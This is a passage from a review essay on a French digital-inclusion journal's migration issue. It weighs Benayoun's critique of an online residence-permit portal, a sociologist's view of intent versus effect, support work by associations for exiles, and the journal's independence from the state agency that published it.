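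Some of her inferences are weaker than the list of faults. An official note said that the portal would serve ten thousand staff, including employees of other ministries and of associations. Benayoun asks how anyone could see this as anything but a wish to cut immigration staff and pass their work to others. An innocent explanation is that several ministries handle foreigners' files and would need access to the same system. Her evidence that associations have taken over work from prefectures is much better. It includes 2014 research by the sociologist Mathilde Pette, who described the associations as the new immigration counters.

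Her best argument concerns a default setting. Applicants have a right to renew their temporary documents while they wait, so the portal could have renewed them automatically. Instead, applicants must apply again, and they often lose their rights because the new document arrives late. According to Rey, this is because the administration would rather risk cutting off people who are entitled to stay than let one person keep a document wrongly. Either setting would be easy to describe to a programmer, but choosing between them is a political decision about which mistake is worse.

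Benayoun concludes that these online procedures resemble policies of "non-reception". The word "policies" suggests intention, which her evidence doesn't fully establish. In an interview about immigrants' pensions in the same issue, the sociologist Sofia Saïah distinguishes more carefully between intent and effect. The Paris region's pension fund closed its walk-in counters in 2017, and many older immigrants turned to associations for help. Saïah thinks the designers never imagined that their system might fail for people unlike themselves, and that its effects were discriminatory even though officials didn't mean to exclude anyone. Her explanation could also account for the children missing from the residence-permit portal, but it works less well for faults that the ministry left in place for years after warnings.

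Benayoun's other article, more practical in tone, looks at three associations that support exiles. One, founded for Chinese families in Paris, began offering digital support in 2021 because of what she calls growing obligations to connect. Its beginners start with paper and felt-tip pens, drawing the words they will later see on a screen. Another, Reconnect, offers an online document safe that people can open without an email address or telephone number. The third, in the Pyrenees, gives each new arrival a home, a bicycle and a laptop. Benayoun evidently does not object to digital tools that are optional and come with human help.

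### A critic in a state agency's journal

The journal's first three issues were published by Société Numérique, the programme that runs national policy on digital inclusion within a state agency, the Agence nationale de la cohésion des territoires (ANCT). Numérique En Commun[s]'s first issue credits two ANCT employees with supervising the journal, and one of them, Pierre-Louis Rolle, signed the opening editorial. By February 2025 the journal was described as a partnership between the programme and vives voies, an association of researchers and designers that Huguet co-founded, and the credits no longer listed an ANCT supervisor. It is unknown how much money the agency contributed or whether its staff read articles before publication.

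Benayoun was therefore criticising the state's online services in a journal that depended on the state. There is little sign that this softened her writing about the Interior Ministry. In an equally harsh foreword to the migration issue, Daniel Agacinski of the Défenseur des droits writes that the administration's failures have become systemic and end up creating the irregular situations it denounces. A public agency that wanted only good news about digital government would probably not have supported this issue.

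However, the ministry was a fairly safe target for this journal. The ANCT's programme supports digital advisers and local help, and Benayoun's article criticises prefectures for refusing to work with such services, so her criticism of the ministry supports the case for the programme. A better test is how the journal treats the ANCT's own policy. In the migration issue, Huguet reviews France Numérique Ensemble, the 2023–2027 inclusion plan that the programme leads. He mentions uncooperative local authorities, hard-to-find prefecture contacts and shrinking subsidies for advisers' posts, but most of his article presents promising local projects. It is much gentler than Benayoun's article on the portal.

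The journal did sometimes publish criticism of its own field. The health issue includes an item on public calls for projects, a common way of funding digital inclusion, under a heading that describes them as a failure. But Benayoun does not ask in either of her articles in the migration issue whether the ANCT's emphasis on training and assistance makes compulsory online procedures easier to maintain. Her remarks at the round table lead to that question, because an administration has less reason to reopen its counters if advisers elsewhere help people use its website.
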